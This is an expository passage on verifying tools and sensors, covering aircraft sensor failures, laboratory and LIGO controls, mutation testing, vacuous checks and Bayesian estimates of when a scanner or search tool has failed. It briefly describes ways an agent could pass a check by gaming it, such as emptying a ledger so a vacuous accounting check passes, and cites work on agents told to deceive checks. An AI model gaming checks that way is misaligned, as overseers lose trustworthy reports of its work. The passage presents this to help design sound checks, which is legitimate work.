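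In the 2014 incident, the computers did reject the working sensor. The A321 had left Bilbao with 109 people on board, and sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The protection activates at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster, and that angle soon dropped below the frozen value. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet a minute until the captain pulled the stick all the way back. About a minute after the crew switched off the autopilot, the computers rejected sensor 3 because it disagreed with the other two.

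The fault message also wrongly identified sensor 3 as the faulty one. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary, and the crew did so, with no effect. The technicians then looked at the angle readings and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. Once the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the protection shut down and they could fly normally again.

Comparing each sensor with the average always produces this outcome. If two sensors show an angle a and the third shows b, their average is (2a + b)/3. The third sensor is then twice as far from the average as each of the others, so it always crosses the threshold first.

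The same kind of fault had opposite effects on the two flights. In 2008, the frozen angle reading was too low for the aircraft's speed, so the computers failed to detect a real stall. In 2014, the reading was above the limit, so they responded to a stall that wasn't happening.

Common causes can make simultaneous sensor failures much more frequent. If three sensors each fail independently on 1% of flights, two or more fail together on about 0.03% of flights. If a common cause, such as careless washing, also disables two of them on 0.1% of flights, double failures become more than four times as frequent, and most come from the common cause. The failed sensors are also more likely to outvote the working one, because sensors that freeze together in steady flight freeze at similar values.

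Flight 888T had a check that avoided this problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Comparing the two is a parity relation between very different measurements, and ice in the sensors could affect only one side of it. The two weights disagreed, and a display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight. According to the findings in Albright, the crew did not notice it.

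### Making a fault visible

When a working sensor and a broken one would give the same reading, an operator can change the system so that their readings should differ. Engineers call this active diagnosis. To test the thermometer stuck at 20.3, the operator could turn up the heating until the model predicts 23. A working thermometer should then read about 23, while the stuck one will still read 20.3.

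A larger change makes the fault easier to see but disturbs the system more. If the reading doesn't change, the thermometer could be stuck or the heater could be broken. Similarly, Chow points out that a mismatch between the force commanded from a vehicle's engine and the vehicle's measured speed reveals an engine fault only if the speed sensor is working.

The pilots of flight 888T were running this kind of test when they crashed. In cruise, a frozen sensor and a working one both showed an angle of attack of about four degrees. In the low-speed check, the pilots slow the aircraft to raise its angle of attack and watch for the protections to activate. With two sensors frozen, the protections would not activate.

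Airbus's manual for customer acceptance flights calls for this check to be done at 14,000 feet. It also requires a briefing on the expected minimum speeds and a plan for stopping the check if the system does not work, according to a Flight Safety Foundation article that draws on BEA's report. The crew improvised the check at about 4,000 feet without discussing those speeds. The aircraft slowed to 107 knots, the minimum speed the protections should have maintained, and kept slowing. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots, sensor 3 triggered the stall warning.

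By then, the test had revealed the fault. But the pilots had no predicted speed at which to stop, and the limits on their displays were too low because the computers had calculated them from the frozen sensors' readings. The captain responded to the stall warning but lost control during the recovery, partly because the automatic trim had moved the tail to its full nose-up position.

### What carries over to software tools

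Parity relations suit software well because they do not require predicting the answer. The developer's agent cannot predict how many flaws a scan will find, but it can count the packages in the project's dependency file and compare that count with the number the scanner read. The two numbers should match however many flaws the project has, just as two thermometers should match at any temperature. A scanner pointed at the wrong folder would probably fail this check even if its list of flaws looked normal.

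Similar relations exist for searches. If every record in a database has exactly one seniority level, the counts for all the levels should add up to the total. The counts from the people-search service that returned zero for "vice_president" would fall short of the total if the agent had used the wrong term for only that level. Narrowing a search should also never produce more results.

Chow's preference for exact relations applies here too. "The scanner should read every package in the file" is a bookkeeping rule with few exceptions, which an agent can investigate. "A project this old usually has some flaws" is less exact, like the aerodynamic relation, so a mismatch can justify a closer look but is weak evidence of a broken tool.

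A plausibility limit requires only a rough idea of what a normal run looks like, not a variance or a probability distribution. An agent can often get that idea from earlier logs. For example, a test suite that normally takes four minutes but finishes in one second probably did not run properly.

A second check is useful only if it can fail independently of the first. Two vulnerability scanners that match software against the same government product lists can miss the same flaw for the same reason. A second language model that reads the same tool output as the first has the same weakness, as Jeffries's verifiers did. Before treating agreement as confirmation, an agent should identify which arguments, databases, wrappers and permissions the two checks share. If a scanner finds nothing, the agent can avoid most of this overlap by looking up one of the project's main packages in its maintainer's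 own security notices.

Majority voting is a poor way to settle disagreements between such tools, because several may miss the same problem for the same reason. A positive result usually gives the agent something specific to check. For example, if two scanners find nothing and a third names a vulnerable package, the agent can look up that package and version directly.

Active diagnosis also works on tools, often more easily than on aircraft. An agent can change a filter's value, as the study of ignored filters did, or plant a known target and see whether the tool finds it. These tests are usually safe for searches and scans, which only read data. Testing a tool that sends messages or changes records requires a test account or some other way to undo the effects, for the same reason that pilots should test stall protection at a safe height.

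### What does not carry over

The innovation test needs a predicted value and a variance, and most tools provide neither. For example, nobody can predict that a scan should find 20.0 flaws with a variance of 0.36. Without those numbers, an agent can see that an empty list is surprising but cannot calculate how surprising it is.

The test for too little variation also needs changing for software tools. Physical sensors are noisy, so a healthy one rarely repeats a reading exactly. Many software tools, however, always return the same output for the same input, so repeated outputs are not evidence of a fault. A search tool that returns zero results 20 times for the same rare word may be working perfectly. An agent can learn more by comparing the outputs for different inputs. If the tool returns zero results for 20 unrelated common words, it has probably failed.

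A cumulative-sum test needs more data than one agent usually has. Suppose 5% of a search tool's replies are normally empty, and a fault raises this to 10%. A test designed for that change, with a moderate alarm limit, would take roughly 200 calls to detect the fault. An agent working on one task may make only a few calls. The company that runs the search tool could collect 200 calls in minutes, so this test belongs in its monitoring system.

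Software faults also depend more on the input than sensor faults do. An engineer can usually treat a sensor as healthy or faulty for a period of time, because a frozen vane affects every reading. A vulnerability scanner can read one package correctly and silently skip the next because it does not support that package's identifier, so a successful check on the first package does not show that the scanner read the second.

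## Testing a tool on something it should find

An agent that gets an empty result can run the same tool on a case where it knows the right answer. If the tool misses a target that the agent planted, its earlier empty result is very weak evidence that nothing is there. Medical laboratories routinely run these known-answer tests and have strict rules about what to do when one fails.

### Controls in a laboratory test

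The PCR test for COVID-19 repeatedly copies chosen stretches of genetic material. A dye glows more brightly as the copies accumulate, and a sample is positive if the glow crosses a threshold within 40 copying cycles. An uninfected patient's sample should stay below the threshold, but an infected patient's sample will too if the reagents have spoiled. The US CDC (2023) therefore has laboratories run three controls alongside patients' samples.

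| Control | Contents | Virus | Human gene | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Ready-made RNA | Positive | Positive | Failed reagents |
| Negative | Water | Negative | Negative | Contamination |
| Extraction | Human cells without the virus | Negative | Positive | Failed extraction of genetic material, or contamination |

If any control gives the wrong result, the laboratory has to discard the run and repeat it.

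Each patient's sample also contains its own control, a human gene that should be present in any good swab. If the test finds the gene but no virus, the laboratory reports "not detected". If it finds neither, the result is "invalid", because the swab may have collected too few cells or the extraction may have failed. A positive result for the virus is valid even if the test doesn't find the gene, since the reaction evidently worked.

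A scanner usually doesn't indicate whether an empty list is a valid negative, so the agent has to decide.

### Signals planted in a running system

The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO looks for tiny changes in the lengths of its two long arms. To test the detectors without waiting for a real wave, its scientists imitate one. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how they push on a mirror at the end of one arm with a laser, varying the laser's power so that the mirror moves much as it would in a real wave. The analysis software should then find the signal. This tests everything from the mirror's control system to the final analysis. Adding simulated signals directly to the recorded data is easier to do in large numbers, but it doesn't test the hardware.

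The injection equipment can fail too. At one of LIGO's two sites, injections meant to run continuously sometimes stopped without warning. A light sensor measures the laser beam reflected from the mirror, so the scientists can check what signal they actually injected before concluding that the detector missed it.

Analysts who know that a test signal is coming may look harder for it, so in a blind injection a small team adds test signals in secret. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an early round in which the number of added signals could be zero, and the analysts did not learn whether there were any until the search was over.

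On 16 September 2010, LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded what looked like two dense stars or black holes merging. The analysts calculated that noise would produce such a signal only about once in 7,000 years, and they wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was a blind injection, a fake secretly added to test both the equipment and their judgement. Some benchmarks hide defects in a similar way to see whether agents check their work.

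Encryption software also needs planted cases, because badly encrypted text looks random, just as correctly encrypted text does. Encrypting a message and decrypting it again is a weak test, because an error in one step can cancel the same error in the other. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a bug of this kind in a compiler written by a coding agent. The compiled programs used the same wrong formula for array positions when writing and reading data, so nothing looked wrong. The bug appeared only when a program had to read an array that Linux had written.

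A cryptographic module can test itself by encrypting a fixed text with a fixed key and comparing the result with a stored answer. Under the older US government standard, modules did this whenever they were switched on. Mozilla's *VE 09* reproduces the requirements, which call for a known-answer test of every approved algorithm. If the results don't match, the module must enter an error state and show an error indicator, and it may not encrypt anything in that state. The current standard lets a module delay testing an algorithm until just before it first uses it.

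Engineers get no alerts when their company's servers are healthy, but they also get none when the alerting system is down. To distinguish these cases, PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* recommends an alert rule that always fires. The monitoring software sends this alert every few minutes to an outside service, which contacts the engineers if the alerts stop. The service has to be outside because a network failure could otherwise block the message reporting it.

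An alert that always fires is useless if nobody would notice its absence. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts*, a manual page for a database product, describes a configuration that discards the notifications to reduce noise. Somebody then has to check the alert list to learn that the alert has stopped. Even a setup that reports a missing alert tests only whether alerts are delivered. A disk-space rule with a misspelled measurement name will never fire, even if the constant alert arrives reliably.

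### Planting bugs to test a test suite

When all of a project's tests pass, the code may be correct or the tests may be missing its bugs. Mutation testing distinguishes these cases by making small deliberate changes to the code, one at a time, and running the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails and "survives" if they all pass.

Suppose a function classifies a package as vulnerable if its installed version is lower than the version that fixed the flaw, here version 5. Its two tests check that version 3 is classified as vulnerable and version 7 as safe.

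| Change to "installed < fixed" | Answer for version 3 | Answer for version 7 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| installed > fixed | Safe | Vulnerable | Killed |
| Always vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Killed |
| Always safe | Safe | Safe | Killed |
| installed ≤ fixed | Vulnerable | Safe | Survives |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill:

score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 3 / (4 − 0) = 75%

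The mutant survived because the suite doesn't test that version 5 itself is safe. Adding that as a third test would kill the mutant and raise the score to 100%.

Equivalent mutants are changes that don't affect the program's behaviour. For example, in a function that returns the larger of two numbers, replacing > with ≥ changes which one is returned only when they are equal, so the result is the same. No test can kill such a mutant, so the formula leaves it out. Because no algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, the exact score is hard to calculate for a large program.

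A high score also applies only to the kinds of bug that somebody planted. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested programs that decide whether an agent has finished its work. After repairs, these programs accepted none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work, but those same pieces had guided the repairs. When the researchers damaged the work in new ways, the unchanged programs accepted 23.3% of it.

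### Checks that pass because nothing arises

A model checker is a program that checks whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a stated property. One common property is that every request receives an acknowledgement within ten seconds. A system that never receives a request satisfies this property, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Engineers call such a pass vacuous.

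Vacuity detection checks for these cases automatically. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a method that generates a second property, that no request ever occurs. A record of the system's behaviour that satisfies this property contains no requests, so it provides no evidence about acknowledgements.

Bhardwaj and his colleagues found 47 vacuous checks in their own code, which had already passed review. One was meant to confirm that an agent had repaired a set of accounts. It tested that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The corrected check also requires the original transactions to be present.

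Another tool was supposed to catch invented legal citations. Its search pattern came from a list of known law reports, so it did not recognise citations to any other report as citations. When the researchers gave it an invented case, it found nothing wrong. Reviewers had missed the fault, but testing the tool on one fake citation during development would have exposed it.

In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark to test whether language models had written working software for running a coding agent. In one test, the software should stop the agent from using a link inside its workspace to read a file outside it. The test passes if the file's contents never appear in what the software sends to the model, so it would also pass if the software could not read files at all. The benchmark includes controls to prevent such passes.

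One control for this test follows the same link from the command line, where the restriction does not apply, to confirm that the link works and the outside file is readable. Another uses the restricted reading tool on a link to a file inside the workspace. If that file's contents don't appear, the software may be refusing every link, or the contents may never reach the place the test checks. When a control fails, the benchmark counts the original test as failed too. Of its 328 tests, 130 have at least one control.

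### A secret scan with a control

Suppose a developer asks an agent to check a code repository for passwords and access keys before publishing it. The agent runs a scanner, which exits with 0 and returns an empty list. Before it reports "no secrets found", the agent can test the scanner:

1. It writes down the exact command, the settings and the repository's latest commit (its most recent saved version). Then it copies the whole repository to a temporary folder, including the history and the scanner's settings file, and removes the copy's link to the online server so that nothing planted there can be uploaded by accident.
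2. It scans the untouched copy. This is the negative control, and it should also return an empty list.
3. It generates two fake keys in a real cloud provider's format. It saves one in a configuration file and commits it. It commits the other and then deletes it in a further commit, so that this key remains only in the history.
4. It runs the same command with the same settings, through the same wrapper.
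5. It looks in the output for each fake key and the file that contained it. A nonzero exit code is not enough, because the scanner might have crashed.
6. It deletes the copy and confirms that the original files and latest commit have not changed.

Suppose the scanner finds only the first key. Its settings turn out to limit it to current files, so the original scan provided no evidence about the history, which the developer is also about to publish. The agent turns on history scanning and repeats the control, and the scanner finds both keys. The agent then rescans the original repository with the new settings.

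If that scan finds nothing, the agent can report: "The scanner found no secrets in the current files or the history. With the same settings, it found both fake keys I planted in a copy."

The agent should choose fake keys carefully, because a working scanner can miss some of them. Scanners often ignore sample keys from a provider's documentation and strings that don't look random enough. Some can also be set to report only keys that the provider confirms are active, which a fake key never is. If the scanner misses a fake key, the agent should check the scanner's settings before calling it broken.

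Testing on a copy can also hide a mistake in the first command. If that command pointed to the wrong folder but the agent types the correct path for the copy, the control will pass even though the scanner never read the repository. The agent can avoid this by running an identical command from the same position inside each folder and comparing the number of files scanned with the number in the repository. Planting the keys in the original repository would test the path directly, but a crash could leave them there.

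### What a passed control leaves open

If a scanner finds a fake key that the agent planted, the agent knows the scanner doesn't always return an empty list. One success is only weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a scanner that detects only half of such keys would pass half the time. If the scanner finds 20 out of 20 independently chosen keys, the agent can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 86%, but only for keys like those it planted.

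A control can also be too easy. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an automated software pipeline whose developers repeatedly fed it false reports to see whether its verifiers would reject them. The verifiers caught all the obvious fakes, such as an investment yield of 999,999%. At first, they caught only 33% of the reports that were out of date or otherwise subtly unsuitable, and 67% of those that mixed real data with false conclusions. Each set had only five or six reports, but a test with only the obvious fakes would not have revealed the problem. After the developers added more verifiers, the pipeline caught everything, but as with the 209 mutants, a perfect score on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones.

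A control that enters the process late leaves the earlier steps untested. The positive control in the COVID-19 test is ready-made RNA, so it can work even when extraction has failed, and the laboratory needs the separate extraction control to detect that failure. Similarly, if an agent's real scan went through a wrapper that discards half the output, testing the scanner directly from the command line won't reveal the problem. The more often a broken tool would also pass the test, the less a pass should raise the agent's confidence.

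When a control fails, the control itself may be faulty. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) had language models write tests for software and ran those tests on a reference program that was supposed to pass. It counted 323 tests as invalid. The researchers later found that their own software had called every test without its arguments, which made 282 of the 323 fail on any program.

### The experimenters' regress

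Controls depend on somebody knowing what the target looks like. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists at the edge of knowledge often don't know this. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell whether their detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't find that out without a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises his view that calibration alone cannot break the circle, and that scientists escape it only through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

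The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can calibrate an instrument with a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for the one they want to detect. Weber's critics sent pulses of energy into their bars, and their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, and that his method would detect that shape better. The critics then tried his method on their own data and still found nothing.

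Weber questioned whether the surrogate resembled the real signal, and no number of successful pulses could settle that. Franklin's case against Weber also drew on other evidence, such as Weber's report of simultaneous signals in his own detector and another group's. Weber had misread the time zones, and the recordings were four hours apart. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin describes the gravity-wave dispute as "not at all typical" of physics, because the surrogate is usually much less controversial.

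Franklin's reply succeeds when people can learn what the target looks like without using the instrument being tested. LIGO's scientists can calculate the shape of a wave from general relativity. According to Biwer and colleagues, moving a mirror differs slightly from a passing wave, but the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. Access keys are an even easier case because the provider fixes their format. A scanner that only matches text therefore cannot distinguish a well-made fake from a real key.

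The reply is much weaker when an agent searches for a new type of security flaw. The agent can plant only types of flaw it already knows, and finding those doesn't show that the tool would find an unfamiliar one. Collins is right that passing a control cannot show that the control was a good stand-in. Evidence that it was has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical theory or a published key format, and may not exist for an unfamiliar flaw.

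### Agents that run controls

Researchers have published little on agents that test their own tools in this way. One of the prompts in *Scientific Agents* (2026) instructs a model to report positive and negative controls "every time", but that isn't evidence that agents do so. The AI scientists in *EurekaBench* (2026) ran controls by holding one factor constant to see whether it explained an effect. This tests an explanation, on the assumption that the instrument works.

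The closest example is *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which agents built programs that check the output of other software. One agent wrote a catalogue of defects, and the researchers ran these defects through the real checks in an isolated area. They confirmed that each run left the installed programs, main code and specifications unchanged, and the agent with the secret scanner should do a similar check.

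The researchers had first told agents to deceive the checks, but safety guardrails led the agents to refuse or stop most of this work. An agent may also refuse to plant a realistic fake key if the request looks like an attack, so the instructions should explain that it is a test.

An agent that writes its own controls may overlook the same cases in both the control and the original work. In Monperrus's project, the coding agent wrote both an operating system and the tests for it, and 12 of the 127 defects were in the testing tools. The worst of them caused a test to report success after a failure.

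## Estimating during a task how far to trust a tool

An agent learns little about whether its scanner works from one empty list. If it scans ten projects and finds nothing in any of them, it has more reason to suspect the scanner is broken, and it can calculate how likely that is.

### A run of empty results

Take the same scanner as before. Each project has a 30% chance of a defect, a working scanner detects 95% of defects, and there is a 10% chance that the scanner is dead. A working scanner finds something in 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5% of projects and returns an empty list for the other 71.5%. A dead scanner always returns an empty list. Each empty list therefore multiplies the odds that the scanner is dead by 1/0.715, or about 1.4. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after n empty lists they are

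odds = (1/9) × (1/0.715)ⁿ

| Empty lists in a row | Probability that the scanner is dead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 7 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 99% |

Later results also change what the agent should believe about earlier projects. After its own scan comes back empty, the first project has a 6% chance of a defect. Once nine more scans come back empty, that chance rises to 23%, because the scanner probably never checked the project. An agent that reports each project as it goes may have to correct its first reports.

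If the scanner finds a flaw in any of the ten projects, it cannot have been dead throughout. A passed known-answer test gives the same assurance without waiting for a real flaw. If the test fails, the odds that the scanner is dead rise 20-fold, because a working scanner misses a planted flaw only 5% of the time. One failed test raises the probability that the scanner is dead from 10% to 69%, about as much as nine empty lists would.

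Known-answer tests matter most when real targets are rare. If only 1% of projects have a defect, the agent would need about 230 empty lists before the scanner was more likely to be dead than working. One failed known-answer test would still multiply the odds that the scanner is dead by 20.

### When results are not independent

Multiplying the odds each time assumes that the results are independent given the scanner's state. Ten scans of the same project are not independent. If the scanner always gives the same output for the same input, the probability that it is dead is still 13% after the tenth scan. Ten projects from one team may also all be clean because the team is careful. If each of that team's projects has only a 5% chance of a defect, ten empty lists raise the probability of a dead scanner to 15%, not 76%. Known-answer tests can be dependent too, because a scanner that misses one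 sample key will also miss 20 copies of it.

An agent that is unsure about both the scanner and the projects should therefore estimate the two together. Stone (2014) notes in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that a joint estimate would have given the Air France investigators a probability that the beacons had failed.

The figures that Stone and colleagues used imply a 16% chance that both beacons had failed, and a 92% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. Suppose, for illustration, that the wreck had an 80% chance of lying in the area the ships covered. Hearing nothing would then raise the probability of beacon failure from 16% to 42%. If a sonar with a 90% detection rate then searched everywhere else and found nothing, the probability would rise to 64%, even though the sonar search did not involve the beacons. An agent can likewise learn about one tool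 from what another tool fails to find.

### Counting successes

Some tools fail now and then and work normally in between. The simplest model treats each call as a coin flip with an unknown success rate. The agent starts with a beta distribution, which spreads probability over all possible rates and has two parameters, α and β. These act like counts of imaginary past successes and failures. After k real successes and m real failures, the estimated rate is

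(α + k) / (α + β + k + m)

With α = 9 and β = 1, the agent starts with a 90% estimate that the tool will work on the next call, and five passed tests raise this to 14/15, or 93%. The chance of getting through a long task without a failure is lower. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this model for language models and defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. After five passed tests, the tool's chance of completing ten more calls without a failure is 14/24, or 58%.

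The agent should count only calls whose outcome it can check. It should leave out an empty list returned with a success status until something else confirms the result. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite images, avoids checking individual calls by giving every call the outcome of its whole task. A tool that worked correctly is therefore marked down if the agent made a mistake elsewhere. The system computed its scores from 10,795 past calls, separately for each type of task and tool configuration. It does not update them during a task, so the agent cannot use them to detect that a tool has recently broken.

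Even with live updates, a success count reacts slowly to a breakdown. If one known-answer test fails, the count with α = 9 and β = 1 lowers the estimate only from 90% to 82%, because it treats the failure as bad luck. The dead-scanner model also starts with a 90% chance that the scanner works, but the same failure lowers it to 31%. The count also ignores order, so after 50 successes followed by 5 failures it still gives 91%, although the tool may have just stopped working.

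### Faults that come and go

A two-state model handles this better. The tool is either working or dead, and it can switch between calls. Let d be the current probability that it is dead, b the chance that a working tool breaks before the next call, and r the chance that a dead one recovers. The agent updates d in two steps:

1. Before the call, it allows for a switch: d′ = d(1 − r) + (1 − d)b.
2. After an empty list, it applies Bayes' rule: d = d′ / (d′ + 0.715(1 − d′)). If the scanner finds something, d = 0.

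If b = 0.02 and r = 0.18, the scanner is still dead 10% of the time, but an average outage lasts only five or six calls. Ten empty lists in a row raise the probability of a dead scanner to 40%, compared with 76% for a scanner that never recovers. No number of empty lists can raise it above 52%, because there is always a fair chance that the scanner has just recovered.

A passed test also loses its value over time. By the next call, the scanner has a 2% chance of being dead again, and after three calls that chance has risen about halfway back to 10%. Testing both before and after an important scan helps. If the scanner passes a test just before a scan that returns an empty list, there is a 2.8% chance that it was dead during the scan. A second pass just afterwards lowers this to 0.5%.

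The agent needs values for b and r, but one task rarely provides enough calls to estimate them. The tool's operator can estimate them from records of past outages.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To use these models, an agent needs to know how often a working tool misses its target. People usually measure this on cases with known answers, but there may be too few of them. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate error rates without known answers, if both are used on two populations with different rates of disease.

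In one population, each person is positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers. Two populations provide six. There are also six unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and a disease rate for each population. If the tests make independent errors, each share gives an equation. For example, with disease rate θ, false-negative rates β₁ and β₂, and false-positive rates α₁ and α₂,

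share positive on both = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

Two solutions fit equally well because swapping "sick" and "healthy" throughout gives the same shares. The analyst chooses the one in which the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study had also measured the miss rates directly in 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and found 3.0% and 3.3%.

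A company could do the same with two vulnerability scanners, running both on a batch of neglected projects and a batch of well-maintained ones. But suppose both scanners use a database that lacks 20% of known flaws, and each finds 95% of the rest. Each scanner's true sensitivity is then 76%. If neither raises false alarms, the method will estimate it at 95% and put the number of flawed projects a fifth too low. These wrong estimates fit the data perfectly, because a project whose flaw is missing from the database gets the same scan results as a clean one. More batches would not help, since the database is missing a fifth of the flaws in each one.

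Shared errors can make an accurate test look unreliable. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four similar blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients and a fifth that worked differently, then analysed the data as if all errors were independent. The fifth test correctly cleared 99% of uninfected people (its specificity). The analysis underestimated this figure, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only about 8% of simulations. Much as the aircraft computers rejected their one working sensor, the analysis tended to treat an infection detected only by the fifth test as a false alarm, because the other four tests agreed with each other.

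Keddie and colleagues recommend including shared errors in the model, which largely fixed the problem in their simulations with five tests. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that with fewer tests, this can add more unknowns than the data can determine. For the two scanners, planting a few flaws that are missing from the shared database would be more useful than improving the model.

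### When another test is worth its cost

A known-answer test takes time, so an agent should run one only if the result could improve its next decision by more than the test costs:

value of a test = expected loss without it − expected loss with it

Suppose a missed defect takes 100 hours to repair, and a manual review takes 10 hours and always finds the defect. After one empty list, the chance of a defect is 5.9%, so accepting the list leads to an expected 5.9 hours of repairs. That is less than the 10 hours a review takes, so without a test the agent should accept the list.

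With a known-answer test, there are two possible outcomes:

- The scanner passes, with probability 82%. The chance of a defect falls to 2.1%, and accepting the list costs 2.1 hours on average.
- The scanner fails, with probability 18%. The chance of a defect rises to 23%, so the agent should order the 10-hour review.

The expected loss is now 0.82 × 2.1 + 0.18 × 10 = 3.5 hours, so the test is worth running if it takes less than about 2.3 hours.

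If the review took only one hour, the agent should order it whether the scanner passed or failed the test, so the test would be useless. The test would also be useless if a missed defect did so little harm that the agent would accept the list even after the scanner failed.

### Agents that keep using a failed source

An agent also has to decide when to give up on a tool. In sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, an observer adds up the evidence after each result and stops once the total crosses a limit. With the scanner that never recovers, a limit of 50% means stopping after seven empty lists in a row.

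Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether language models stop in this way. Seven agents answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs for each question, with a budget of eight actions including the final answer. When a search failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs every search failed, and in others the tool recovered after one to three failures, so neither quitting at the first failure nor continuing to search was right in every run.

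The researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask an agent what it thought of each result, so that the question could not affect what it did next. The models whose judgements they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they generally searched until the budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point. When forced to answer, it got 114 right from memory.

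An agent that stops late may be responding to the evidence or only to the number of steps it has taken. To distinguish these, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step after an unbroken run of useless results and after a run of useless results that followed a useful one. None of the four ordinary open models was more likely to stop after the unbroken run. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping depended partly on the evidence without any help.

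Extra instructions did little to fix this. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models mostly answered on the last allowed action, and when the researchers doubled the budget, these models moved their answers to the new limit. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly. The researchers also showed agents a running count of their useless results, but the smaller models did not use it to decide when to stop.

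The researchers then had the surrounding software enforce the rule. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software let it do nothing but answer. Success on a permanently failing source rose from 0% to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. A crude check for words shared between the result and the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgement, so the improvement came mainly from acting on the evidence.

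The rule can also stop an agent too soon. In one test, the source recovered after exactly five failures, just as the rule cut the agent off. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 43% to 29%. When the source recovered after four failures, neither model's success rate changed by more than two percentage points. The right limit therefore depends on how long outages usually last, which the two-state model represents with the recovery rate r.

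These agents could often answer from memory, but an agent cannot remember whether an unfamiliar project has a security flaw. An agent that gives up on a scanner should therefore try another tool or report that the check failed. Zhang and colleagues also gave agents a slower backup search that always worked. When the main search failed from the start, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95% of questions, compared with 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the main search after five useless results raised Llama's success from 5% to 22%.

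### Search tools that can refuse

A search tool could make this decision easier by reporting when it has found nothing useful. But a typical search engine scores passages against the query and returns the few that score highest, even if none contains the answer, so it reports no error.

*Search Engines Never Say No* tested what happens if the tool predicts its own failures. The researchers ran each of 557 questions twice on an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the passages that answer it and once without them. Their simplest predictor used only the scores of the returned passages, summarized in 14 statistics such as the top score and the gaps between scores. They trained it on searches whose success they knew, and set its threshold so that it wrongly refused on at most 5% of answerable questions in a separate calibration.

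The predictor missed most failures. With Qwen3-8B on one of the two question sets, it refused at least once on 37% of unanswerable questions and 7% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, a refusal raises the probability that the answer is missing from 50% to 84%. The absence of a refusal lowers it only to 40%, so an agent should not take the absence of a refusal from such a predictor as a sign that the search worked.

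To study the agents' reactions separately, the researchers also made the tool refuse on every unanswerable question and varied the message. The table shows how often each agent said it did not know the answer to these questions, averaged over the two question sets.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 14% | 28% | 2% |
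| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 18% | 29% | 2% |
| An empty list | 91% | 49% | 3% |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 90% | 50% | 4% |
| The code and an explanation | 94% | 57% | 3% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% | 5% |

The warning had almost no effect while the irrelevant passages were still visible. Removing them made the biggest difference for Qwen3-8B, and explicit advice helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most. The empty list worked well here partly because "nothing" was not a possible answer to any of these questions.

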